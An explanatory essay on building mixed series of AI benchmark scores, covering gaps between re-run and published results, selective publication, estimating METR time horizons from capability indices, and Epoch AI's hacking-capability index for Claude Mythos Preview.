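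One shared model isn't enough either, because the gap between re-run and published scores varies by model. On GPQA Diamond, it was 0.42 in log-odds for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.1. Their average would be wrong for both, even though they come from the same developer. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3 across models, estimating the average gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes nine shared models.

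Even a well-estimated γ doesn't correct for a developer's choice of which scores to publish. Suppose a model takes ten tests, and its scores vary around the level its overall capability predicts, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes the best five, they will average about 3.7 points above that level. An evaluator who re-runs those five may get the same high scores, because the model may really be better at those tasks. Only the five unpublished results would reveal the bias, so an evaluator with a limited budget learns more from running some of the tests the developer left out.

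### When too few scores overlap

People have a good reason to estimate time horizons from other benchmarks, because METR sometimes publishes its measurements late or skips a model entirely. Ho and colleagues tried this using their capability scores:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65 on the original scale, the formula gives 181 minutes, while METR's old estimate was 138. For Claude Opus 4, at 2.26, it gives 43 minutes, half of METR's old estimate of 86. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so it describes the overall trend well, but an individual estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. METR's horizons are now one of the inputs to the index, so agreement between the two is no longer fully independent evidence.

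In February 2026, one forecaster used a similar method to estimate horizons for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, refitted the models' capabilities using ten benchmarks in all, and related them to the horizons of eight models that METR had measured. But GPT-5.3-Codex had only three usable scores and Opus 4.6 had four. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%.

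The first fit nevertheless put Opus far ahead, mainly because Opus did very well on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles for which Codex had no score. The forecaster distrusted this result because they suspected that both developers had published their models' best scores. They guessed about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Adding it to the fit made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder, which put Codex slightly ahead of Opus even though neither model's own scores had changed. The ranking reversed because it depended on difficulty estimates for tests with scores from very few models.

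METR later measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The forecaster's guess of 8.7 hours falls inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any reasonable guess.

Anthropic has a similar problem on a much larger scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards, describes an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Despite the collection's size, few scores connect the private data to the public data, so the internal results aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

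### A mixed index for hacking

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies the method to a dangerous capability. It combines scores on about fifteen hacking benchmarks, taken from AISI, Lyptus Research, public leaderboards and developers' system cards. The released version of Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

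The appendix shows how much checking this took. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that different developers' scores on Irregular's CyScenarioBench were comparable, but couldn't get the details of XBOW's private test. It used AISI's network-attack results only from runs with a 100-million-token limit. The exception was GPT-4o, which had a 10-million-token limit but stopped improving well before reaching it. Some benchmarks allow one attempt per task and others allow 8, 12 or 16. This is acceptable as long as every model on a given benchmark gets the same number, because extra attempts make the benchmark easier for all of them.

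However, the hacking index can't measure how fast hacking ability is growing. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each specialised index is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. If scores on hacking tests rose unusually fast, the software would mostly give those tests steeper slopes instead of showing faster growth. The index can reveal a sudden jump, such as Mythos Preview's, but forecasters need another source for the doubling time of hacking ability.

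### Rules for building a mixed series

Every point should be labelled with its source, protocol version and the date the compiler collected it. METR's chart uses two colours to mark the three points carried over from the old protocol, so readers can see which part of the line depends on them.

The compiler should fit the trend twice, with and without the published scores, and report both growth rates. Dropping published scores often removes the oldest models too, so a change in the growth rate may come from the shorter period. To separate this effect from the effect of mixing scores, the compiler can also fit the mixed series over only the dates that the re-run scores cover.

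Scores from before and after a protocol change should share a line only if some models, including weak and strong ones, have scores under both protocols. The range matters because the METR ratios show that the conversion can differ between weak and strong models. OpenAI changed the setup of its internal capture-the-flag tests between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI enters the results as two separate benchmarks. The rise from GPT-5's 27% to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% falls entirely after that change. Unless OpenAI publishes scores for some of the same models under both setups, the chart should show two lines with a gap between them rather than extend the later line back to o3.
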